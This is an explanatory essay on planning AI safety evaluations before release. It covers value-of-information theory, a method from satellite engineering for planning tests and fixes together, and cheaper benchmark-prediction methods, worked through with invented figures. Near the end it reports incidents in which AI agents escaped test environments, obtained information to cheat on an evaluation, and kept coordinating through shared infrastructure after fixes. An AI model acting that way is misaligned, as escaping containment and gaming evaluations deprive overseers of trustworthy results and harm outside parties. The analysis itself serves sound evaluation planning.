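Overlapping tests are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, but some tests are worth more. In the table, one more evaluation after a flag is worth nothing, because even a pass would leave the model at 76%. Two more evaluations are worth $10.2 million, because two passes would bring it to 93.5%. If each cost $3 million and the developer ran the second only after the model passed the first, the pair would cost about $4.5 million on average. A planner that looked only one step ahead would stop after the flag and miss an expected net gain of $5.7 million.

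Krause and Guestrin give a simpler example. Someone can guess which of two equally likely labels is correct, or decline to guess. A right guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −3, and declining scores 0. Two independent clues are each right three-quarters of the time. With one clue, guessing scores 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as declining, so either clue alone is worth nothing. With both clues, the person can choose to guess only when the clues agree. Both are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the pair is worth 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16 on average.

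A developer is more likely to face this problem when it starts well below its release threshold, for instance after a bad result or when the potential harm is very severe. It may then need several good results before release becomes the better choice.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

The obvious remedy is to look further ahead, but the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of evaluations. Ten pass-or-flag evaluations, each unused, passed or flagged, give 3¹⁰ or 59,049 situations. A computer can easily work backwards through them all to find the best next step in each. Thirty evaluations give about 206 trillion situations.

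There is unlikely to be a general shortcut for calculating the value of a set of observations. Krause and Guestrin proved that the calculation is in general as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, even for "naive Bayes" models, in which one hidden quantity influences every result and the results are otherwise independent. The example above has this structure, with the model's safety as the hidden quantity. For such models in general, no efficient method can even guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true value unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

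Choosing the best observations within a budget is even harder in polytrees, which are Bayesian networks with no loops when you ignore the direction of the arrows. Finding the best plan for choosing each observation based on earlier results is at least as hard.

These results cover the worst cases, and many real lists of evaluations will be easier. The researchers also point out that random sampling can estimate the value of information to within a small fixed amount, so a developer that only needs an answer to the nearest million dollars may be able to get one. But sampling only estimates how much a given set of tests is worth, and the planner still has to search for the best set.

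Krause and Guestrin found efficient methods for computing the optimal plan of observations when the quantities form a chain, meaning that each depends directly only on its neighbours. They compared these methods with greedy choice, which always takes the observation with the largest expected immediate gain. In one test, the methods chose which hours of the day to read a temperature sensor. When readings were allowed in fewer than about half of the 24 hours, the optimal methods reduced expected uncertainty by several per cent more than greedy choice. In a DNA-labelling task with six questions to an expert, the optimal method's classification error was 25% lower than that of greedy choice.

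### When is greedy choice good enough?

Greedy choice works well if observations have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that adding one to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that includes the small one. If adding observations also never reduces the value, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for the same number of observations.

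Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, has this property when the observations are independent once the hidden quantities are known. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction in this setting unless P = NP.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extended the guarantee to plans that respond to results. It holds when the expected gain from an observation is never negative and never rises as other results come in. Greedy choice then achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive plan with the same number of observations, and at least 86% if it can make twice as many observations as that plan. When costs differ, the planner should choose the observation with the largest expected gain per dollar.

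Using earlier results to choose the next test can save a lot of testing. Suppose 1,000 tasks are ordered by difficulty, and a model can do every task up to some point and none beyond it. A tester can find that point in about ten tasks by trying the middle one and then halving the remaining range each time. Golovin and Krause's reasoning implies that any order fixed in advance would take at least 125 tasks on average. Real models are less consistent, so the saving would usually be smaller.

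The value of information for a release decision doesn't always meet Golovin and Krause's condition. In the table above, one more evaluation is worth nothing after a flag but $20.7 million after a flag and a pass, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. Golovin and Krause also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that without their condition there are problems where no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best plan's value. Their example is a treasure hunt in which groups of observations together encode the treasure's location.

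They suggest that a planner can sometimes use a substitute goal that does have diminishing returns. Information gain is a natural candidate, but it can favour the wrong tests. For example, after two passes, a third evaluation would still reduce the developer's uncertainty about the model but could not change the release decision. If the list of evaluations is short, the planner would do better to work out the whole decision tree.

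Greedy choice is also limited in release planning because Golovin and Krause's framework does not directly cover actions that change what is being observed, such as fixing the model.

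## How are tests and fixes planned together?

A fix changes what earlier tests measured, so a planner who chooses tests and fixes together must track which results still apply. Xu and colleagues built a planning model that does this for engineered products. Xu's doctoral dissertation (2022), *Design of Joint Verification-Correction Strategies for Engineered Systems*, gives a fuller account, including how a repair alters the probabilities. Both works use satellites as examples.

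### Hidden faults and visible results

The planner starts with a Bayesian network that models the system. Some of the network's quantities are hidden, such as whether a computer's processor is fast enough, and others are test results that engineers can see. In a small example from Xu, the processor's speed affects the speed of the whole computer, and each speed has its own test. If the processor fails its test, the engineers also lose some confidence in the computer's speed, even before they test it.

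Each probability table in the network has a row for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on, so the tables grow quickly. The table for a part that depends on five others, each either sound or faulty, has 32 rows. Xu instead estimates how likely each cause is to produce a fault by itself and then combines the estimates. The five-cause example then needs only six estimates, one for each cause and one for a fault with no outside cause. The shortcut works only if the causes act independently, which Xu lists among the method's limitations.

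### Three fixes to a satellite payload

Xu gives the example of a hypothetical communications payload that goes through three rounds of tests and fixes. The payload has a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna. The engineers want to be 90% confident that it will transmit with enough power, and they start at 68.9%.

| Round | Bad result | Confidence after tests | Fix | Confidence after fix |
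|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generator prototype fails | 67.5% | Redesign the generator | 71.6% |
| 2 | Amplifier fails | 73.4% | Build a new amplifier | 84.2% |
| 3 | Generator and amplifier fail when connected | 73.8% | Repair the cable | 90.8% |

Xu treats each fix as uncertain evidence. For a redesign, the planner adds new quantities to the network and links them to the old ones, so past results still inform the new design. For a replacement or repair, the planner keeps the network's structure and adds a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the part works than if it doesn't. In the example, according to records, 95% of such cable repairs succeed, so the ratio is 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Without the failed test result, the connected assembly had an 89.8% chance of working, or odds of 8.8 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 19 gives about 167 to 1, or a 99.4%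 chance.

Xu leaves out the failed test because a fix voids earlier results that depended on the corrected part. The planning algorithm applies this rule to every test linked directly to that part in the network. The fix voids passes as well as failures, so engineers can lose evidence they have already gathered and may have to run the same tests again.

Voiding a failure also raises confidence by itself. When the engineers replaced the amplifier, confidence in the payload rose by 10.8 percentage points. Dropping the failed test accounted for 7.2 of those points, and the evidence that the new amplifier worked accounted for the other 3.6.

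This is reasonable for a replacement, because bad workmanship in one amplifier is little evidence about the next. It is riskier for a repair, which keeps the old part. If 95% of repaired assemblies work, the engineers should be about 95% confident in this one, but the calculation gives 99.4% because it combines the repair record with the assembly's high probability of working before it failed the test. At 95%, confidence in the whole payload would be 87.8%, below the engineers' threshold. Xu also allows experts to directly estimate the probability after a repair, which avoids the problem if they take the failed test into account.

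An AI developer could make the same mistake. In the first example of 1,000 models, 80% were safe before testing, and retraining fixed three in four of the unsafe models. If the developer discarded a flag and then applied a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 for the retraining, it would calculate a 92% probability that the retrained model was safe. The correct figure is 83%, because a flagged model is more likely than an untested one to be unsafe, and retraining fails to fix a quarter of unsafe models. With a release threshold of 90%, the developer would release a model that it should have tested again. Experiments are needed to measure how often retraining removes a fault.

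### Taking turns

The planning model divides development into steps. In each step, the planner chooses one test and then one fix, and either can be "no activity". The planner can't repeat a test while its last result is still valid. In Xu's version, a fix is available only after a failed test, and the planner can use each fix only once. Planning ends when confidence reaches the threshold or when the planner chooses not to run another test.

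These rules keep the problem finite, but some don't suit AI well. A developer may retrain a model several times for the same fault, run many evaluations at once, or add a safeguard without waiting for a bad result. Xu acknowledges that activities in real projects often run at the same time and that the model would need changes to handle this.

Suppose an AI developer has time for two steps. As in the examples in the previous section, its model has an 85% chance of being safe, and its evaluation flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Retraining cures three in four unsafe models and spoils none of the safe ones, and the evaluation works equally well on the retrained model. (These figures are invented.) One possible joint plan has four branches:

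- The model passes twice. It is now 99.1% likely to be safe, and the developer releases it.
- The model passes and is then flagged. The developer retrains it, which raises the probability from 76.1% to 94.0%, and releases it without another test.
- The model is flagged, and the developer retrains it. The probability rises from 41.5% to 85.4%. The model then passes, which brings it to 96.3%, and the developer releases it.
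- The model is flagged, retrained and flagged again. The probability is 42.2%, and the developer withholds it.

Retraining is the same in each case, but whether the developer must test again depends on what it knew beforehand. Always retesting after a fix would waste money on the second branch, while never retesting would lead the developer to release too many unsafe models on the third and fourth.

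### Putting a value on a plan

Xu and colleagues first calculate the value of each path through the tree. If a path, *Z*, ends with probability P(correct | Z) that the system works, its value is

U(Z) = B × P(correct | Z) × I(Z) − test costs − test-failure costs − fix costs

where B is the revenue from a working system. I(Z) is 1 if the probability reaches the release threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so a system that falls short earns nothing. The costs are those of all the tests, failures and fixes along the path.

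The value of the whole plan is the average over its paths:

U(plan) = Σ P(Z) × U(Z)

The probability of a path, P(Z), is the product of the probabilities of the results along it. In the tree above, the first flag has a probability of 20.5%, and a pass after retraining has a probability of 79.8%, so the third branch has a probability of 16.4%.

To find the best plan, the planner works backwards from the end. Let V(s) be the value of the best plan from state *s*, which records the tests and fixes so far and their results. If confidence has reached the threshold, V(s) is B × P(correct | s). If the planner stops below the threshold, V(s) is zero. Otherwise, the planner compares the available activities:

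Before a test: V(s) = max over tests *t* of [−C(t) − P(fail | s, t) × F(t) + Σᵣ P(r | s, t) × V(s after r)]

Before a fix: V(s) = max over fixes *f* of [−C(f) + V(s after f)]

C is the cost of the activity, F(t) is the test-failure cost, and *r* is the test result. Xu's dissertation includes P(fail | s, t), which the preprint by Xu and colleagues leaves out here. Without it, the test-failure cost would be counted even when a test passes.

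### The missing harm cost

In this objective, a faulty system that goes into service earns no revenue but causes no further loss. At 90% confidence, the formula credits the plan with 90% of the revenue and subtracts nothing for the 10% chance of a fault. A frontier developer would need to subtract the expected harm. If L is the harm cost, the payoff from releasing a model is

B × P(safe) − L × (1 − P(safe))

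and the payoff from withholding it is zero. The release threshold then follows from the costs as L/(B + L). In the previous section's example, with B at $100 million and L at $1,000 million, it was 90.9%.

A company or regulator can instead impose a threshold as a constraint, as Xu and colleagues do with their 90%. The two-step example shows that even the right threshold doesn't make up for the missing harm cost. Suppose each evaluation costs $2 million, each flag costs another $3 million, and retraining costs $5 million. The table compares the plan above with an otherwise identical plan that releases the model after a first pass. Both meet the 90.9% threshold.

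| Plan | Value without harm cost ($ million) | Value with harm cost ($ million) | Chance of releasing an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test again after a first pass | 87.5 | 69.5 | 1.8% |
| Release after a first pass | 88.1 | 52.1 | 3.6% |

If the developer ignores the cost of harm, releasing after the first pass looks slightly better than running a second test, although it doubles the chance of releasing an unsafe model. Once confidence is above the threshold, another percentage point of safety adds only $1 million in revenue. Counting the harm as well raises the value of that point to $11 million, which makes the second test worth well more than it costs.

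Working backwards gives the same answer. After a first pass, releasing the model immediately is worth $58.5 million, while testing again is worth $80.4 million. After a first flag, retraining and retesting is worth $40.0 million, while giving up is worth nothing. The better choice in each case is weighted by the probability of a first pass (79.5%) or a first flag (20.5%). Subtracting $2.6 million for the first evaluation and its expected test-failure cost then gives $69.5 million.

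An imposed threshold can still be useful alongside a harm cost, for instance when the developer doesn't trust its own estimate of the harm. If the threshold is above the break-even point, the developer must gain more confidence than its own costs would justify. A lower threshold makes no difference, because the developer would already lose money by releasing a model at that level of confidence.

An earlier formulation did include harm. In *Set-Based Design of Verification Strategies*, Salado (2019) calculates the expected cost of a set of tests as the sum of the test costs, the expected rework costs and an impact cost. The impact cost is the probability of a fault in the deployed system multiplied by the loss that fault would cause. In *Dynamic Contracting of Verification Activities by Applying Set-based Design*, Salado and Xu (2019) set that loss at $60 million in a small invented case.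 Their table of outcomes implies that the impact cost was about 84% of the expected total.

That formulation, however, included neither revenue nor an option to withhold the system. In a larger case in the same study, Salado and Xu replaced the impact cost with revenue that the system earns only above a threshold. *A Parallel Tempering Approach for Efficient Exploration of the Verification Tradespace* and the joint planning model kept that form. A planner for a frontier model would need to account for both revenue and harm if the model is released, and include the option to withhold it.

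### A satellite instrument

Xu and colleagues tested their method on an optical instrument for a satellite. They generated the probabilities and costs artificially, so the results show how the method behaves but not how much a real project would save. A working instrument earns $20 million, and the release threshold is 90%. The costs alone would produce that threshold only if the harm cost were $180 million.

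The small version of the problem has five hidden parameters, each with its own repair, and nine tests. Each repair is done or not done, each test is unused, passed or failed, and the next activity is either a test or a fix. That makes 2 × 2⁵ × 3⁹, or 1,259,712 states. (The preprint has 2⁹ instead of 3⁹, but its total is correct.) Working backwards through all the states took about 27 hours and gave a plan worth $7.788 million, with 24 possible paths of up to seven steps.

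The large version has ten parameters and 22 tests, which give about 64 trillion states. Working through them at the same speed would take roughly 158,000 years.

The researchers therefore wrote a search program that builds one complete plan at a time. At each step, it picks the activity with the highest score, which combines the best value found so far with a bonus for options it has rarely tried. After finishing a plan, it works backwards through the steps and saves any improved values for the next attempt.

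Xu and colleagues score an option by its best result, whereas similar methods usually use the average. A gambler choosing between slot machines might use the average because a lucky pull can't be repeated, but a planner who has found a good plan can use it, however many bad ones came before.

| Method | Small problem: value ($ thousand) | Time (hours) | Large problem: value ($ thousand) | Time (hours) |
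|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 7,788 | 27.2 | Not feasible | – |
| Search using best results | 7,781 | 2.1 | 8,478 | 28.4 |
| The same search with predicted values | 7,781 | 3.4 | 8,487 | 51.9 |
| Search using average results | 7,747 | 2.5 | 7,011 | 78.3 |
| Random search | 801 | 1.9 | 0 | 20.3 |

On the small problem, the search came within 0.1% of the best possible value in less than a tenth of the time. Random search is a weak comparison because the researchers limited its plans to fewer than 50 activities, while the exact plan has 93. On the large problem, nobody knows how far 8,487 is from the best value.

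The search's bonus for rarely tried options also needs tuning. On the small problem, the search settled on a plan worth 7,608 when the bonus was too small, and reached only 7,089 after more than six hours when it was too large. Even at the chosen setting, it stopped trying other first tests after about 500 of its 5,000 plans. Adding a machine-learning model to predict the value of unvisited states kept more options in the search, but improved the result on the large problem by only about 0.1%.

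The most worrying result was that the best plan for the small problem fell in value from 7,788 to 76 when Xu and colleagues valued it with the large network. The large network includes five more parameters that affect whether the instrument works, and the plan does nothing about them. On most paths, confidence ended below 90%, so the instrument earned nothing.

The 90% threshold makes this fall steeper. The objective gives little reward for confidence above 90%, so the original plan only just reaches that level, and its confidence never exceeds 91.9% on any path. A small error in the system model can then push a path below the threshold. In the large network, several paths ended at 87% to 89% confidence, though the instrument would still probably have worked at those levels.

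The value of 76 also assumes that the engineers discover the missing parameters in time to hold the instrument back. If they didn't, they would deploy it with more confidence than the evidence supported. An AI developer would be more likely to make this mistake, because it has no parts list to check its system model against.

The exact plan also never uses the test with by far the highest test-failure cost, $15 million, of the nine in the small problem. It makes sense to avoid a test that might destroy expensive hardware. But a safety planner should be concerned if the test-failure cost is mainly a delayed release, because an objective with no harm cost could then lead an AI developer to avoid the evaluations most likely to bring bad news.

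### Does choosing the fixes pay?

Planning fixes separately from tests is much simpler, because engineers can follow a rule such as repairing the tested part whenever it fails and confidence is below a set threshold. Xu compared joint planning with three such rules on a communications instrument with six parameters and six tests, again using invented figures. The joint plan was worth $11.5 million, while the rules with thresholds of 20%, 50% and 90% were worth $4.6 million, $8.8 million and $9.8 million, respectively.

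The joint plan was therefore 17% better than the best rule, though it took almost six hours to calculate instead of one. It could delay a repair, skip it or repair a different part from the one that had failed its test. But repairs were also modelled differently. Under the rules, a repair restored confidence to the level that a pass would have given, while in the joint plan it updated confidence through a likelihood ratio. Some of the 17% may come from that difference.

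If a developer can't build a full joint plan, the results suggest that the rule that called for repairs most readily is a sensible fallback. It was the best of the three rules and captured 85% of the joint plan's value.

### Replanning after each result

Salado and Xu studied a simpler way to use results as they arrive. The planner finds the best sequence of remaining tests, runs only the first test, updates the network and plans again. The idea comes from set-based design, in which engineers keep many options open and discard them as they learn more.

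In their small case, the engineers could run four tests over six periods, which allowed 198 sequences. The best sequence began with a test of a prototype. A pass raised confidence in the final system from 76% to 84% and left 55 possible sequences, while a failure lowered confidence to 57% and left 115. Updating the plan after each test gave an expected cost of $3.004 million, compared with $3.214 million for committing to the best sequence at the start.

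The saving is about 6.5%, partly because the contracts let the engineers who replanned stop testing at 95% confidence but made the others pay for every test they had ordered. On a much larger network, with 21 parameters and 29 tests, replanning raised the expected value by 3.6%. Salado and Xu warn that their figures are synthetic and do not measure how much a real project would gain.

A complete joint plan contains a response to every result, so a developer doesn't need to replan as long as its assumptions hold. Xu's method assumes that the priors stay the same throughout, but a developer may learn something the plan doesn't cover, such as a new way to get round a safeguard. It would then have to update its system model and plan again from that point. Replanning may suit AI better than following a decision tree drawn up months earlier, although it also gives a developer under pressure more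 chances to change its assumptions in its own favour.

### How often to test

Engineers often test early and frequently because faults become more expensive to fix as a product develops. In one of Salado and Xu's examples, correcting a component costs $200,000 before assembly and $1 million afterwards, when engineers must take the system apart to reach it.

Frequent testing is still not always best. Xu notes that earlier models by Kulkarni assume that engineers always make a correction when the system is not in its ideal state. If so, and if a later test would find the same fault anyway, an extra early test is worth running when

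p × (R(later) − R(now)) > C

where *p* is the probability that the early test finds a fault, R is the cost of fixing it at each time, and C is the cost of the test. If the cost of fixing a fault doesn't grow, the early test saves nothing.

In Salado and Xu's large-network example, the value of an early test depends on when the next test takes place. One test costs $300, and the fix costs $1,800 in the first of five periods, $2,538 in the second and $7,200 in the last. If the next test is one period later, the early test must have at least a 41% chance of finding the fault to be worth its cost. If the next test is in the last period, a 6% chance is enough. Frequent testing therefore makes sense when fixing costs rise steeply between tests, tests are cheap, or faults are common.

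False alarms make an early test less valuable, because each one may lead to an unnecessary fix. But the test is worth more if it might catch a fault that later tests would miss, or if the system could do harm before the next test, as an AI model might when staff use it heavily before release.

Xu suggests that when faults arise unpredictably, letting some accumulate and correcting them together may be cheaper than fixing each one as soon as it appears. An AI developer might collect several faults, address them in a single round of retraining, and then repeat the affected evaluations only once.

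## Which evaluations tell most for their cost?

An evaluation is worth little if the developer can already predict its result. In the earlier example with a prior of 85%, a second evaluation was worth $20.6 million after the model passed the first, because the two evaluations' errors were independent. If the second instead repeated the first result four times in five and was independent the rest of the time, it would flag the model only a fifth as often, and its value would fall to $4.1 million. A predictable result adds little whether the two evaluations agree because they share errors or because both are accurate.

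Three methods published in 2026 use this predictability to save money. BenchPress predicts a model's scores on some benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) from its scores on others. PACE predicts scores on expensive agent benchmarks from cheap questions, and EarlyEval predicts the outcome of an agent's run before it ends. Their developers tested them mainly on general abilities such as coding and reasoning, so using them for safety evaluations goes beyond most of that testing.

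### Filling in missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their 2,604 scores covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that the scores behave as if two numbers largely determined each model's results. The first tracks general ability. The second separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those that are relatively good at web search and competition mathematics.

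Predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors and became worse with more. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no gaps. This second finding is less convincing because the block with the most benchmarks (13) had only six models, and two factors can explain much of the variation among six models in almost any data.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score, *s*, to log(s/(100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so that a rise from 90% to 93% counts about as much as one from 50% to 60%. It then rescales each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prediction is

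predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

The offsets are how far the model's and the benchmark's known scores lie above or below the overall average. The two *u*'s belong to the model and the two *v*'s to the benchmark. The program finds the *u*'s and *v*'s by fixing one set, solving for the values of the other that best fit the known scores, and then swapping, with a small penalty on large values.

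Suppose a model's known scores average one standard deviation above the mean, and the last term for a certain benchmark is −0.14. Rescaling has already made the overall average and the benchmark offset zero, so the prediction is 0.86. If the benchmark is centred on 50% and has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, this converts back to a score of 70%. (These figures are invented.)

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. When two models' true scores were at least five points apart, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

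### Choosing five benchmarks

A developer must still run some benchmarks on a new model to predict its scores on the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose these greedily, adding whichever benchmark most reduced the error in predicting all the others. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.9 points. Choosing from only 25 cheaper benchmarks gave an error of 4.55 points. The best of all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks had an error of 4.47 points, so greedy choice lost very little accuracy here.

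These errors are somewhat too low, because the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted already known scores as predictions with zero error.

In a harder test, the researchers predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But known scores again counted as perfect predictions, so revealing more of them lowers the error even if the other predictions don't improve. Going from five known scores to ten cut the error from 5.7 points to 0.5 for Grok 3 Beta, which had only 21 published scores, but only from 7.0 to 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79. The extra five scores are therefore probably less useful than the medians suggest.

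Individual predictions can also be far off. BenchPress gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true score 90% of the time, and these ranges are about 27 points wide. However, it can identify its more accurate predictions. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable.

### Replacing agent tasks with cheap questions

Agent benchmarks are expensive because the model works through many steps with tools. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 to attempt, while a question on a typical non-agent benchmark costs about a cent. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) looked for sets of 100 cheap questions that could predict a model's scores on four agent benchmarks.

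They drew the questions from 19 cheap benchmarks, using results from 14 models. They chose one group of questions because models that did well on them also tended to do well on the agent benchmark. For the other group, they also considered how much each question contributed to the main patterns across the whole pool. A regression turned each group of results into a predicted agent score, and the final prediction was a weighted average of the two.

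The researchers left out one model at a time, chose the questions using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The average error was 3.8 points, ranging from 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.8 on GAIA, a test of general assistants. PACE picked the better of two models in 84% of comparisons. Its success rate was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 79%, despite the small error there, perhaps because the models' scores were close together.

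The set-up costs are much higher than the price of 100 questions. Running the whole pool of nearly 60,000 questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $890. If every model cost the same, running it on all 14 models would cost about $12,500, even with their agent scores free from a public leaderboard. A full run of the four agent benchmarks costs about $1,270, so the method would pay for itself after about ten new models. The method therefore suits a developer that tests many versions during training better than one deciding about a single release.

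### Stopping a run that is already decided

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original tasks but stops many of the runs early. In one of its examples, an agent took 45 steps to repair software but made its only code change at step 23. It spent the remaining steps checking a repair that was already correct.

EarlyEval trains two classifiers on completed runs by other agents on the same benchmark. After each step of a new run, one estimates the probability that the agent will succeed and the other the probability that it will fail. They use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the timing of edits, as well as a comparison with the correct solution if the benchmark provides one. The run stops when either probability reaches a preset threshold.

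The researchers collected more than 21,000 runs on three benchmarks and tested the method on agents it had not learned from. On TerminalBench, which consists of command-line tasks, they tested it separately on new models and on new scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work).

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Input text saved | Average change in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
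| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new model | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |

A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs $715 to $935 for the three frontier models that Shi and colleagues list. If costs fell in proportion to the number of steps, EarlyEval would save roughly $190 to $240 per run. A lower threshold would save more, cutting the steps on this benchmark by 63%, but it would change agents' scores by 4.1 points on average. The researchers recommend the method for repeated testing during development and full runs for final scores.

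### Why this is harder for safety

All three methods assume that a new model will resemble past ones. PACE's choice of questions for SWE-bench Verified shows how this assumption could fail. The benchmark's coding tasks are described in text, but 65 of the 100 questions PACE chose involved images, because these best separated the 14 models. Most of the models could already do the cheap coding questions, so those questions did little to separate them. If a developer trained its next model heavily on code but not on visual puzzles, PACE could underestimate it.

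Past models provide no examples from which to learn the warning signs of a new kind of dangerous behaviour. Its absence from those models is also only weak evidence that it is rare. If models were independent draws, a behaviour present in 19% of them would still have a 5% chance of appearing in none of PACE's 14. With BenchPress's 84 models, a behaviour present in 3.5% would have the same chance of being missed. Models from the same developer often share data and methods, so the actual evidence is even weaker.

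BenchPress's table includes one benchmark labelled as safety. It was the hardest to predict from a single other benchmark, among those that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compare. Its strongest correlation was 0.62, with a coding test, while the median benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match. This is only one safety benchmark, and some of the high correlations rest on as few as five models, but the result suggests that capability scores are a poor substitute for safety tests.

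Even closely related skills can change separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Behaviour can even improve as ability grows, as it did between Sol and Astra in OpenAI's honeypot test.

Early stopping can miss rare successes. When EarlyEval predicted that a run on SWE-bench Verified would fail and stopped it, the prediction was right 96.7% of the time. If a developer stopped 200 runs of a cyber evaluation this way with the same error rate, about seven of them would have gone on to succeed. The average score would change little, but a single success can show that a model has a dangerous ability. The developer would also miss anything the model did later in the run, such as breaking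 a rule after finishing the task.

### From a predicted score to a changed decision

Running a benchmark is more useful when the score could change a decision. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that scores 50 or more on a cyber benchmark, and BenchPress predicts a score of 20. With a range 27 points wide, the true score is probably between 6.5 and 33.5, so running the benchmark is unlikely to change the decision. If the prediction is 45, the range is just as wide, but it goes from 31.5 to 58.5 and includes the threshold of 50, so the developer should run the benchmark. If the harm would be extreme, even a prediction of 20 may not be safe enough to rely on, because one true score in ten falls outside the range.

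OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August 2026 because results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not need an exact score to make that decision.

It was harder to tell whether Astra had actually reached the Critical level, and more benchmark scores might not have settled it. Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" (very well-protected) targets, but OpenAI's expert tests produced working attacks on two well-protected systems. The two groups may define a hardened target differently. Still, a developer that relied only on Irregular's results might have placed Astra below Critical, so the expert tests were probably worth far more than another set of standard exercises.

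Biology provides a similar contrast. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure. Those using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those using only the internet. But when 153 novices did practical work in a laboratory, access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a series of tasks. A developer that ran only the writing test might have greatly overestimated how much its model helped novices in practice. The studies also differed in other ways, and a non-significant result does not prove that the models gave no help.

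### What a plan should count as a cost

The savings from EarlyEval and PACE are small compared with the other costs of a release decision. In the first section's example, a delay costs $5 million a week, or about $500 a minute. Saving $240 on a benchmark run would therefore pay for about half a minute of delay. A plan should include at least four costs:

cost of an evaluation = computing + expert time + delay + (probability of damage × size of damage)

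The computing for a difficult test can be cheap. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the test clearly separated them from it. But the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access. The $168 is also unlikely to include the expert time needed to build the network. AISI said the result supported the Critical rating that OpenAI had given both Astra models, so even this cheap and informative test may not have changed any decision about them.

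Most of the cost of a human trial is people's time. The laboratory study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) lasted eight weeks and had 153 participants. Each worked alone on five tasks. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If each participant worked 20 hours a week at $30 an hour (invented figures), their time would cost about $730,000, before staff, equipment and laboratory space.

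The study also shows that a slow trial's results can be out of date by the time they are published. It tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trial this long can still inform later decisions, but the delay would be a heavy burden on a developer that waited for one before every release.

The time an evaluation takes matters only if it moves the release date. If three evaluations take two, five and eight weeks and run at the same time, dropping the five-week one saves no time, while dropping the eight-week one brings the release forward by three weeks. Quick tests that run before slow ones, as in the companies' two-stage procedures, add their own time to the schedule but may make the slow ones unnecessary.

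Damage during a test can cost more than the rest of the evaluation. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated test environment and, according to CSIS, obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Hugging Face then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events, although AI tools cut the work from days to hours. OpenAI paid for its own pause in training, but Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation, also bore some of the cost.

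Xu's formula doesn't quite fit this case because it counts a test-failure cost only when the test gives a bad result. That makes sense if a failed test means a broken satellite part, but an AI agent can cause damage whatever its score. The probability of damage depends on both the agent's abilities and how well the developer contains it, so the planner should estimate it separately from the probability of a bad result.

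That estimate should rise after a warning. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI discovered weeks before the break-in that agents in training were coordinating through shared infrastructure. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and the agents re-established contact within days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. After such incidents, a developer should either improve its containment before the next dangerous test or assign that test a much higher expected cost.

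### Ranking three evaluations

Suppose a developer can run a quick automated test, a realistic cyber exercise with agents, or a trial with human participants. As in the earlier example, the prior is 85%, releasing a safe model is worth $100 million, and releasing an unsafe one costs $1,000 million. The exercise delays the release by two weeks, and the human trial delays it by ten. The exercise also has a 2% chance of causing $150 million of damage, including damage to outsiders. All the figures are assumptions. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

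| | Quick test | Agent exercise | Human trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 5% |
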